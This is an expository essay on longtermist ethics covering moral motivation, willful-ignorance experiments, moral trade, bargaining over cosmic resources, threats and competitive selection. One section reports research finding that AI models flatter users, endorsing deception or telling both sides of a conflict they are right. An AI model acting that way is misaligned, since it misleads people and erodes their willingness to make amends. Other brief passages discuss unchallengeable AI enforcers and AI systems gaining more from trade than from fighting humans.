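Some philosophers distrust this motive. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger and chooses his wife. If he also needs to check that morality permits this, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that good people care directly about honesty, justice and those they love, and that caring about these things only because they are right is a kind of fetish. Maria's defenders can reply that she can love her husband for his own sake and still want to know whether she is wronging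 people she will never meet. Having both motives would be enough for the optimist, as long as her concern to do what is right prevails in the decisions that matter most.

Forethought doubts that many people are strongly motivated to act on what they come to believe is good. People today rarely act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn. Instead, they want more of the things they already like, including their own power.

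### Does a moral belief bring a desire with it?

Internalists about moral judgment think that someone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least a little more averse to stealing than they would otherwise be. Externalists think a person could sincerely believe this without being any more averse to stealing.

Smith defended internalism with the example of a voter who plans to support a libertarian party until a friend persuades them that voting for the social democrats would be right. If the voter is a good and strong-willed person, they will now want to vote for the social democrats. An internalist can explain this easily, but an externalist has to add a standing desire to do whatever is right, which Smith calls a fetish. Externalists answer with the amoralist, who knows that cheating is wrong and doesn't care, and with people with severe depression, who can keep their moral beliefs but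 lose the will to act on them. Because of such cases, Smith claimed only that moral beliefs motivate people who are being practically rational.

People might not do what is best on either view. If internalism is true, believing that something is best gives them some motivation to do it, but a stronger desire can outweigh that motivation. They may also avoid learning what is best, which Forethought suggests may be why people dislike lectures on their duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people can accept that duty without being motivated to give.

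People may also decline to act on a conclusion they expect to reach. Forethought asks you to imagine buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of honest reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight, and would spend the money differently. You would probably still buy the present, because you don't let the views you might come to hold decide what you do now. You wouldn't be making a factual mistake or being weak-willed.

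Forethought suspects, without survey evidence, that this attitude is common. It expects most people to reject reflecting on the good as confused, to assume that their own views would survive it, or to see their more reflective self as alien and unwelcome. The birthday present example may also be a poor guide to larger choices, because people have a special attachment to their partners. They might let a philosopher decide what to do with a galaxy they will never see, even if they would never let one choose the present.

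### Choosing not to know

Economists have tested whether people avoid moral knowledge that would cost them money. In the baseline version of an experiment by Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, participants chose between $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. About 74% chose $5 for each, according to Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

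In another version, the computer hid the stranger's payoffs, which were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed. Participants could reveal them for free by clicking a button, but Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% never did. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% of participants made the fair choice, half the share in the baseline.

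Participants who didn't know the payoffs had an excuse for taking the extra dollar, because they could reason that the stranger would get $3 on average either way, so taking it seemed harmless. Among those who clicked and discovered a conflict, 75% made the fair choice, about the same as in the baseline. Kuang and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

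Larson and Capra tested whether people had stayed ignorant only because they hadn't bothered to click. They ran the experiment on paper with 54 students. Those who had to decide opened one of two folders, so finding out took no more effort than not finding out, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Just over half still preferred not to know. The share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, though the groups were very small.

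Across many such experiments, the effect is smaller but still substantial. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information. When people could avoid the information, they behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often than when the experimenters told them the consequences. Grossman and Hua compared 14 studies, in which between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant. They note that some of these participants may just not have been paying attention.

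So most people choose to learn the facts, and many of those who don't would have behaved well if someone had told them. But participants in the original experiment had only a dollar to lose. If a moral truth required people to give up most of what they owned, they would have a far stronger reason to avoid learning it.

### Do ethicists behave better?

Professional ethicists teach moral arguments, so they can't easily avoid them. If understanding such arguments were enough to change how people live, you would expect ethicists to behave better than their colleagues.

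Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, reviewed 18 measures of ethicists' behavior, all from studies that one or both of them had led. Ethicists voted as often as other professors. They replied to 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, compared with 59% for other philosophers, a difference that could easily be chance. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of the measures, they counted ethicists as breaking a norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568.

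For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust asked 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about their moral views and their own conduct. The gap between belief and behaviour was clearest for eating meat.

| Group | Said regularly eating mammals is morally bad | Ate a mammal at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
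| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

In a survey of professors, ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten one recently. Some ethicists did act on their views, since 27% said they never ate mammals, compared with 14% of professors outside philosophy. Ethicists' views on how much people should give to charity were less closely correlated with their own giving (0.33) than those of professors outside philosophy (0.62). Across all the behaviours in the survey, ethicists acted on their views about as consistently as the other professors.

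Surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and in China later gave broadly similar results, although ethicists in the German-speaking countries were more likely than their colleagues to be vegetarian. Some of the measures concern minor matters, such as whether people shut doors quietly at conferences. We also can't tell from comparing professions what the same people would have done if they had never studied ethics. Still, years of training in moral reasoning had no obvious effect on how the ethicists treated others.

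### A class on meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested the effect of moral argument more directly, with a controlled experiment on 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article about giving to charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, who did not know anyone was looking.

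Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect on what students bought, because of his work on ethicists. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the topic, correctly predicted that students would buy less meat. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Opinions moved further than purchases, with 43% of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

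Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, got a similar result with 730 new students. Among the 113 whose purchases they could track, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% after a class on meat ethics. The share held steady among 226 students who had not had the class.

Reasoning may not have caused the change. The teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the first study were all vegetarians, and students may have copied someone they liked. Students who took the class on charity, however, were slightly less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. When the researchers sent everyone a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, only 10% of those in each group who used it bought a meal without meat.

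The two experiments are still the best evidence here for the optimistic view. An hour of discussion and a short article changed what some people did when they thought nobody was checking. Much longer and better arguments might have a larger effect, although the evidence on ethicists suggests that the effect could level off early.

### Making it easier to act well

An optimist can also say that people fail to act on their beliefs mainly because doing so is expensive, and that abundance would make it cheap. Grossman and Hua cite evidence that people avoid moral information less when being fair costs them less. In another trial, students who learned about meat's effect on the climate ate less of it for at least three years. Their choice was easy because, according to Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time*, their college always offered plant-based meals at the same price as meals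 with meat.

Abundance makes it easier to fulfil duties that cost a fixed amount. If avoiding harm to others costs $1,000 a year, that is a tenth of an income of $10,000 but a millionth of an income of $1 billion. But some duties require more resources as people get richer. If the best future requires people to put 90% of all resources towards something they don't care about, they must give up 90% however much they have. Abundance also doesn't make it easier to become a kind of being you would hate to be. It therefore supports the claim that default futures would be very good more than the claim that they would be near-best.

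People can also commit themselves in advance. In *Give More Tomorrow* (2011), the economist Anna Breman had a charity ask its monthly donors to increase their gifts. The average increase donors agreed to was about a third larger when it would begin two months later than when it would begin at once. People with advanced AI could go much further, for instance by telling an AI system to work out what is best and spend half their wealth on it. They would need to want the good *de dicto* only when they gave the instruction.

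Ignorance might even help people do what they believe is good. Grossman and Hua describe people who choose not to learn what a kind act will cost them, so that they won't be tempted to back out, but they say such behaviour is rare and fragile. Someone who expects an unwelcome answer may also never give the instruction, or may keep the right to cancel it, just as signatories of the Giving Pledge can withdraw their pledges.

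Institutions can act on beliefs that individuals neglect. Few people would check whether a factory poisons a river, but many will vote for inspectors who do. Small changes to the rules can also have large effects. Grossman and Hua report that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to see the stranger's payoffs, and fewer still when they saw the payoffs unless they opted out. Linh Vu, the lead researcher on the meta-analysis, suggests making the ethical option the default instead of trying to make people feel guilty. Vu adds that moralising threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to look away.

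But someone has to want the better rules, and Forethought warns that people may vote to show loyalty to their group rather than for what they think is best. It also warns that competition might shape the long-run future more than anyone's decisions do, in which case a society could fail to achieve an outcome that nearly all its members wanted.

### Who would people ask for advice?

The hope that people will delegate to wise AI advisers assumes they will choose advisers willing to challenge them. They may instead choose AI systems that share their outlook, as politicians do with staff.

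AI companies have a reason to offer advisers that agree with users, because people prefer them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues report that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

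In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues described moral conflicts to AI models from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong. Developers can train models to flatter less, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too agreeable. Newer models may do better. But a company whose model gives honest moral criticism will still have to compete with companies whose models reassure users.

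An honest adviser might not persuade anyone either. Forethought points out that an argument that would convince you after a million years of thought may not convince you today, and compares making such an argument to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People would often have to take the adviser's conclusion on trust. They already do this with doctors, but a patient and a doctor both want the patient to get well. Someone whose adviser tells them to want something different has no such shared goal to rely on, unless they already wanted to do whatever is best.

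## Would bargaining give every group most of what it wants?

Even if only a few people ever want to do whatever is best, they could get much of what they want by trading with people who care more about other things. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money. In a summary of the argument, Will MacAskill calls this kind of exchange the most likely way for humanity to get close to eutopia, though he sees major risks along the way.

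### Trade between people who disagree about morality

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to help the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

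Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. This can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. To each of them, the two campaign gifts together would then be worth as much as $500 for their own side. They should still agree if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

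A voluntary deal must leave each party at least as well off, by their own moral view, as they would be without it. If several deals meet this condition, the parties' bargaining power affects which one they choose. If every joint project favours one side too much, they can toss a coin between projects, or the favoured side can give money to the other side's favourite charity.

Moral trade is rare today, and Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. If Paul agrees to give up meat in a trade with Victoria, she has to believe that he isn't secretly eating it and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Even Paul may not know whether he would have. Contracts and penalties can help prevent cheating, but they can't show what Paul would have done without the trade. Some people might even start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.

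A few markets have appeared despite these problems. In the 2000 and 2004 US elections, websites let voters in different states swap votes, so that a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to cancel Republican and Democratic donations against each other and send the money to charity. It closed before any trades were made, probably because of the rules on political donations.

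### What advanced AI would change

Forethought expects advanced AI to remove many of the obstacles to bargaining. Huge numbers of AI delegates could search for good deals and negotiate them with very little effort. AI systems could also make contracts that nobody can break, which would make it much easier to trust that people were keeping their promises. But people might still doubt that a deal had changed anything. For example, someone who could edit their own mind might acquire a taste for whatever their neighbours hated, and then demand something in return for giving it up.

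Groups in a civilisation that could reach other stars would also have more to trade. Some might want rocky planets to live on, while others wanted to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Groups that cared most about our own solar system could trade with groups that would be just as happy with a distant galaxy. People who wanted to help those alive now would need resources soon, but others could wait. Some groups would accept the risk of finding that aliens had already settled a galaxy, and others would give something up to avoid it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly have in mind bargaining before anyone settles space widely, so groups would be trading claims to resources that nobody had reached yet.

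People with similar values can be worse trading partners than people with different ones. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. No single act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, because she wants something different.

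### Three ways to divide the galaxies

Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and doesn't mind what happens elsewhere, while a second group values all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. The first group starts with 90% of every galaxy and the second with 10%. The first group can trade its share of the other galaxies for the second group's share of the Milky Way. It then has everything it wants, and the second group has all but one of the galaxies, so both score almost exactly 1 by their own standards.

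The second group started with only a tenth of the resources, and it would have done almost as well with a thousandth. The deal works because the first group is easy to satisfy and has no ideals about how people in other galaxies should live. A religious group that wanted everyone everywhere to follow its faith would demand more in return.

Bargaining achieves nothing if both groups have linear views and want the galaxies for incompatible purposes. A group that owns 90% of the resources then scores 0.9, and a group that owns 10% scores 0.1. If one group gives the other a galaxy, it loses exactly as much as the other gains. A lottery doesn't help either, because a 10% chance of owning everything is worth 0.1 to the group with 10%, the same as its current share. If that group is right about what matters, the future is worth only 0.1.

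The same two groups could both gain if some use of resources appealed to both of them. Forethought's example is a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom, which might agree to create a society of blissful and wise beings. Suppose that each group gets 0.7 from a unit of resources in such a hybrid society, compared with 1 from a unit in its own favourite use. They put one third of all resources into the hybrid and two thirds into the larger group's favourite use. The larger group scores

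2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.90,

and the smaller group scores

1/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.23.

The larger group has lost nothing, and the smaller one has more than doubled its score. This is the best deal the smaller group can get. If the larger group bargains as hard as it can, only a seventh of the resources goes to the hybrid, which leaves the smaller group at 0.10 and raises the larger one to about 0.96. If they meet halfway, they score about 0.17 and 0.93.

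The smaller group's gain depends heavily on how good the hybrid is. In each row of the table below, the larger group stays at 0.90, and any resources outside the hybrid go to that group's favourite use.

| Value of the hybrid to each group, per unit | Share of resources in the hybrid | Smaller group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 |
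| 0.9 | 100% | 0.90 |

The groups have nothing to gain from bargaining if a hybrid is worth 0.5 or less to each of them. The hybrid has to be worth about 0.83 to each group for the smaller group to reach 0.5 and so regard the future as mostly great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups with linear views would often find hybrids this good. They think the vast majority of possible experiences would produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. A compromise picked at random would then be useless, but negotiators could search an enormous number of possible societies for the few that both sides liked. Nobody knows how good the best of those would be.

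Even a perfect hybrid could only double the scores of two equal groups, from 0.5 to 1. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal under 100 different sets of values. Levies to fund moral public goods could bring much bigger gains to large numbers of people.

If the correct view is linear, its success may therefore depend mainly on how many resources its supporters have before they trade. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists might make up about one in 100 of the people with linear wants. People whose wants were easier to satisfy could sell their distant galaxies cheaply, so altruists might end up with 1% of the galaxies instead of 0.1%. They would still have to compete for the rest with people who wanted monuments or copies of themselves, and they might disagree with each other.

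### When only a few people hold power

Trade can't help a moral view that nobody in the bargaining holds. Suppose one person in a million would come to accept the correct view and use most of their resources to promote it. That is about 8,000 people alive today, which might be enough if everyone took part in the bargaining. But if 1,000 people picked at random held all the power, there would be only a 0.1% chance that any of them was among the 8,000.

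Advanced AI could easily concentrate power. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that once human labour had lost its value, whoever could spend the most on running AI systems would have the greatest cognitive abilities. Resources in space could make the gap in power permanent. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system. These could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the leader could outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone.

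In the comments on *How to make the future better*, MacAskill says a dictator would probably not have good moral views, and would have nobody to trade with. A commenter is more worried about a decentralised world, where competition might derail progress in philosophy and make people miss much larger opportunities. Both could be right, because people need somebody to trade with and time to work out what they want.

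### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals might agree to share power while they are still unsure who would win a race for it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only 1. If each country's welfare rises with the logarithm of its resources, this gamble is as good as having

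√(10,000 × 1) = 100

units for certain. An agreement to split the resources equally would give each country 5,000, or 50 times as much.

They would have to agree early because, with these numbers, the stronger side would prefer the gamble to an equal split once its chance of winning rose above about 92%. The result also depends on both countries caring much more about avoiding ruin than about winning everything. If they valued resources linearly, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and they would have no reason to share.

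Individuals may also find it easier to agree early. If people bargained today, many might settle for a long and comfortable life. Once they had that, their remaining wants might be linear and much harder to satisfy. People who don't yet know what they will believe after long reflection may also accept a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew it would go against them. But an early agreement may lock in mistakes that more reflection would have corrected.

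No court can force a great power to keep an agreement. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same rate, so that neither could ever win by breaking the agreement. During the Cold War, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences, which kept both sides vulnerable to retaliation. The two countries might also build AI systems that enforced the agreement even against their makers, though nobody has tested such systems. Forethought considers deals between major powers the most promising kind but also the hardest to achieve.

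A commenter in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) fears that lasting rivalry in space would lead to war, threats and a wasteful scramble for resources. He would prefer that the two countries build a single superintelligence that aims at the good. That could prevent much conflict, but the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether that one system's conception of the good was correct.

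### Who would own the galaxies?

People can only trade galaxies if others respect their claims to them. In *On owning galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen ridicules the idea that someone's OpenAI shares will soon buy moons and galaxies. He thinks people who expect property rights to survive superintelligence lack imagination. If property rights don't survive, groups would bargain based on what each could take by force, and a small group with good values might have nothing to offer.

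Secure property rights could cause a different problem. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which people's wealth before advanced AI turns into permanent ownership of cosmic resources. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass whose members are rich by the standards of 2026 and might have very good lives. But when groups with linear views can't find a good hybrid, how much each group gets depends on its starting share, so who happened to own stock in the 2020s could determine most of the value of the future.

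Enforcement would be difficult because an offender could be millions of light years away by the time anyone noticed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a universal code. The code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. The AI would have to prevent violations, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Forethought admits that nobody can build a perfectly reliable system today, and suggests it may be wise to delay the probes until people have thought carefully about the rules.

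### Majorities, and those with no seat

Wide participation doesn't guarantee a good bargain if a majority can forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's example is the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people have little interest in these drugs, but a hedonist could argue that they offer some of the best experiences people can buy. A future majority might likewise ban the best experiences because it found them strange or distasteful.

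Trade can sometimes help a minority avoid a ban on something it wants. Ord notes that an independent senator who holds the balance of power often supports several government bills in exchange for the one policy they care about most. A minority could similarly offer to support the majority on other issues if it drops the ban. But this works only if the majority doesn't feel strongly about the ban, and many people refuse on principle to trade their vote on a moral question.

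Some of those affected by a deal may have no say in it. Ord warns that a moral trade only has to be better according to the people who make it, and can make the world worse according to everyone else's values. He expects more trades to help outsiders than to harm them. That is reasonable when the outsiders' values resemble the traders', but a deal between two groups of meat eaters needn't help pigs. Animals and digital minds would depend on whether someone making the deal was willing to give something up for their welfare.

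AI systems might be able to bargain for themselves. *AI rights for human safety* argues for giving them the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. When a reader asked whether capable AI systems would then end up owning everything, a co-author replied that much depends on whether humans would still have an advantage in producing some goods. If they didn't, AI systems might have no lasting reason to trade with them.

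### Threats

Bargaining can also destroy value. One group might demand more resources by threatening to do something that another group considers terrible. A voluntary trade leaves each party at least as well off as it would have been without the other, whereas the victim of a threat would usually prefer that the other party had never existed, whether or not the victim gives in.

Threats could do enormous damage even if people rarely carried them out. Suppose 99% of resources go to good purposes and 1% to carrying out threats. If a unit of bad counts as much as a unit of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which is still near-best. If a unit of bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

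Victims who gave in every time would prevent this damage but could lose most of their resources. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they care about what happens to others and are less willing to make threats themselves. The law already prohibits many kinds of extortion but still permits some threats that destroy value. Forethought suspects that it may be very hard to define objectively which threats to prohibit.

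Nobody knows how common threats would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject in depth, and researchers publish little about it because publicity could make threats more likely. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why preventing threats could be worth large sacrifices.

### Which moral views would do well?

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these points by asking how likely a mostly-great future is under different moral views. They assume that people with the correct view have some resources and can trade. The views differ in whether they treat value as linear or as having an upper limit, and in how much weight they give to bad things.

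| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit; goods and bads go into one total; bads don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit; goods and bads go into one total; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit; goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and perhaps no better than extinction | Likely |
| No upper limit; bads don't weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
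| No upper limit; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

The third row may look surprising. In a civilisation that spans billions of galaxies, even 1% of the resources is a vast amount. If a view subtracts the bad from the good before it applies any limit, a huge surplus of good can still bring the future close to the maximum. But if it applies separate limits to good and bad, any good beyond its limit adds nothing and can't make up for the bad. If the bad then reaches an equally large limit, the future is worth nothing overall.

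If no one made threats, trade would give people who hold most of these views nearly everything they value, and only those with linear views would be likely to fall far short. Some views also take very few resources to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend devoting a small fraction of all resources to such views, since this could achieve a near-best future according to many of them while leaving almost as much for everyone else.

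### Many communities as insurance

A liberal pluralist can defend a world of many independent communities without knowing which moral view is correct. If one community makes a terrible moral mistake, it spoils only its own part of the world. People can compare ways of life, copy those that work and leave places they dislike. Forethought makes a similar point about great powers, arguing that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everybody, whereas even two rival systems would leave room for comparison and trade.

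Suppose that each community has an independent 10% chance of finding the right values. If one community controls everything, the chance of success is 10%. If 100 communities each control a hundredth of the resources, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%.

Pluralism is excellent insurance if one successful community is enough to achieve most of what matters.

Dividing the world helps much less on a linear view. About ten of the 100 communities would find the right values, so if the others produced nothing of value, the future would be worth about 0.1. A single community with a 10% chance of success has the same expected value. Division makes total failure much less likely, but it nearly rules out a mostly-great future, because at least 50 communities would have to succeed.

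The pluralist can reply that communities learn from each other. If the ten successful communities persuaded half of the other 90 to adopt their values, the future would be worth 0.55. But people would have to recognise better values when they saw them, and the evidence on moral progress and reflection doesn't guarantee that they would. The communities' mistakes might not be independent either, since all 100 could go wrong in the same way if they relied on similar AI advisers.

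Pluralism does more to support the claim that the future would be very good in absolute terms. Most people could live in a community they liked, and a bad ruler could harm only those who couldn't leave. Ensuring that people could leave would be far easier than getting every community to make the best possible use of its galaxies.

But more communities also mean more chances for one of them to create suffering on a vast scale. If each of the 100 had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Someone who gives great weight to suffering would want a few rules that no community could break, such as the ones Forethought wants its nightwatchmen to enforce. Most pluralists could accept this, since free societies already forbid torture. But Forethought wants every inhabited star system to have an enforcer that nobody can challenge, so a mistake in the code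 would affect all the communities at once.

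## Would people who care about the long run gain most of the influence?

Independent communities can compete as well as trade. Suppose some use their resources to make people happy while others put everything into growth. The growing communities would own more and more of the world, and might eventually own nearly all of it, although hardly anyone had wanted that result. Leisure, beauty, kindness and perhaps even consciousness could disappear because they use resources without helping a community compete.

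Christiano thinks this worry is mistaken because surviving, getting rich and fending off attackers help with almost any long-term goal, so competition gives selfish goals no advantage over kind ones. If one person wanted to fill the universe with happy people and another wanted to fill it with copies of himself, the altruist would gather resources as eagerly as her rival, or join with others to stop him, and create her happy people later.

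### Selection for patience

According to Christiano, competition rewards patience. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One family spends 4% each year and the other spends 1%, so their fortunes grow by about 1% and 4%. After a century the patient family is about 19 times as rich as the other, and after three centuries about 6,500 times. People who care about the distant future may also have more children to influence it, or use their political power to shape how government will work in a hundred years. Christiano concludes that if selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then.

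Evolution hasn't worked like this so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals rarely act for the sake of distant consequences, so the ones that spread had direct drives to eat, fight and reproduce. People also can't pass on their values reliably. Children make up their own minds, and a foundation meant to last for centuries has to keep hiring staff, whose values gradually replace the founder's. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles by letting people build successors that plan far ahead and share their makers' goals.

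Patience helps altruists only if people who care about the distant future mostly care about others. Christiano thinks they do, because most selfish wishes concern the near term. He guessed that humanity's long-run wishes were only modestly worse than his own. But someone who wants a billion copies of themselves to live for a billion years is as patient as any altruist. So Christiano's prediction that selfish preferences will die out applies only to people with a narrow idea of who counts as themselves.

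If patient people gained most of the influence, people who only want a comfortable decade might lose out, but patient altruists, egoists and zealots might remain in roughly their original proportions. Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. If value is linear in resources, the future would still have less than 2% of the best feasible value.

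### What if fanatics spread faster?

Neil Crawford turned Christiano's argument into a mathematical model in *Should we expect the future to be good*, which he published in September 2024. It uses the replicator equation, which describes how groups' shares of a population change when they spread at different rates:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = Σ xⱼfⱼ.

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the population. A group's share rises whenever the group spreads faster than average, whether by having children or winning converts.

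Suppose first that patient altruists are 1% of the population and spread 10% faster than everyone else. Their share will keep rising towards 100%. Crawford says they reach 5% within 7 units of time, which could be years or decades, but his equation gives about 17. The ratio of altruists to others has to rise from 1/99 to 1/19, which takes

ln(99/19) / 0.1 ≈ 16.5

units. After 7 units the altruists would have only about 2%. Crawford's figures for a 50% advantage are correct, with altruists at about 10% after 5 units and 60% after 10. The mistake doesn't change who wins in the end, but it makes a modest advantage look much faster than it is.

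Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want to impose a vision that the altruists would hate. They start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for altruists and 1 for everyone else. His equation then gives these shares:

| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
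| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | Under 0.1% |

The altruists' share grows while most people are impatient, peaking just above 20%. Once fanatics make up half the population, the average rate passes 1.5 and the altruists' share starts to fall.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever, but he thinks it equally implausible that altruists would always outpace every fanatical group. Careful, impartial concern for others may appeal to people in peaceful and prosperous times, but Nazism and Maoism spread rapidly when people were frightened and wanted to belong to something.

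Another of Crawford's examples is more encouraging for altruists. They start at 5% and spread at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. One fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, but the altruists eventually outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical group's rate averages only 0.92. A movement that surges and then quickly fades may therefore do little lasting harm to the altruists' position. But Nazi rule in Germany ended because other countries defeated it, and other countries might not be able to defeat a movement that controlled the most advanced AI.

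Crawford also doubts that patient altruists would gain influence over impatient people. Altruists have more reason to avoid drastic and irreversible actions, because they care about everyone affected, know the results are hard to predict, and suspect their own values may be mistaken. Someone with short-term aims may act boldly and change the distant future by accident.

Concern for others can be a handicap in a contest for power, because altruists may see some good in a world run by someone else. Suppose that altruists can race a rival for control of the world, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining everything for both sides. They value winning at 3, the rival's victory at 2 and ruin at 0. Racing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to them, which is less than 2, so they prefer to concede. A rival who sees no value in the altruists' victory would rather race than concede at the same odds.

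### Could a civilisation that wanted happiness keep up?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the idea that good values could survive competition. In 2012, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible, and the worlds they settle contain little happiness or even a lot of suffering.

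Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then use their resources to make people happy. They therefore don't have to lose to the Locusts by stopping to build good worlds along the way.

The Eudaimonians' only permanent handicap is that their probes must carry instructions about what to do later. Any self-copying probe already needs engines, factories, shielding, AI systems and a vast store of technical data. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to the data and slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be one hundredth of a light year behind. Luck would matter far more, since a meteorite or an awkward gap between stars could delay either side for much longer.

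This argument assumes that reachable space is finite, which it is, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. In endless space, even such a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

Shulman also assumes that the probes' goals stay the same. If goals changed at random with each copy, probes that no longer valued happiness might reproduce faster than the rest. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, so he expects such changes to be many orders of magnitude rarer than mutations in living things. The Eudaimonians must also be able to defend the stars they have settled, since the Locusts could otherwise invade once the empty stars ran out.

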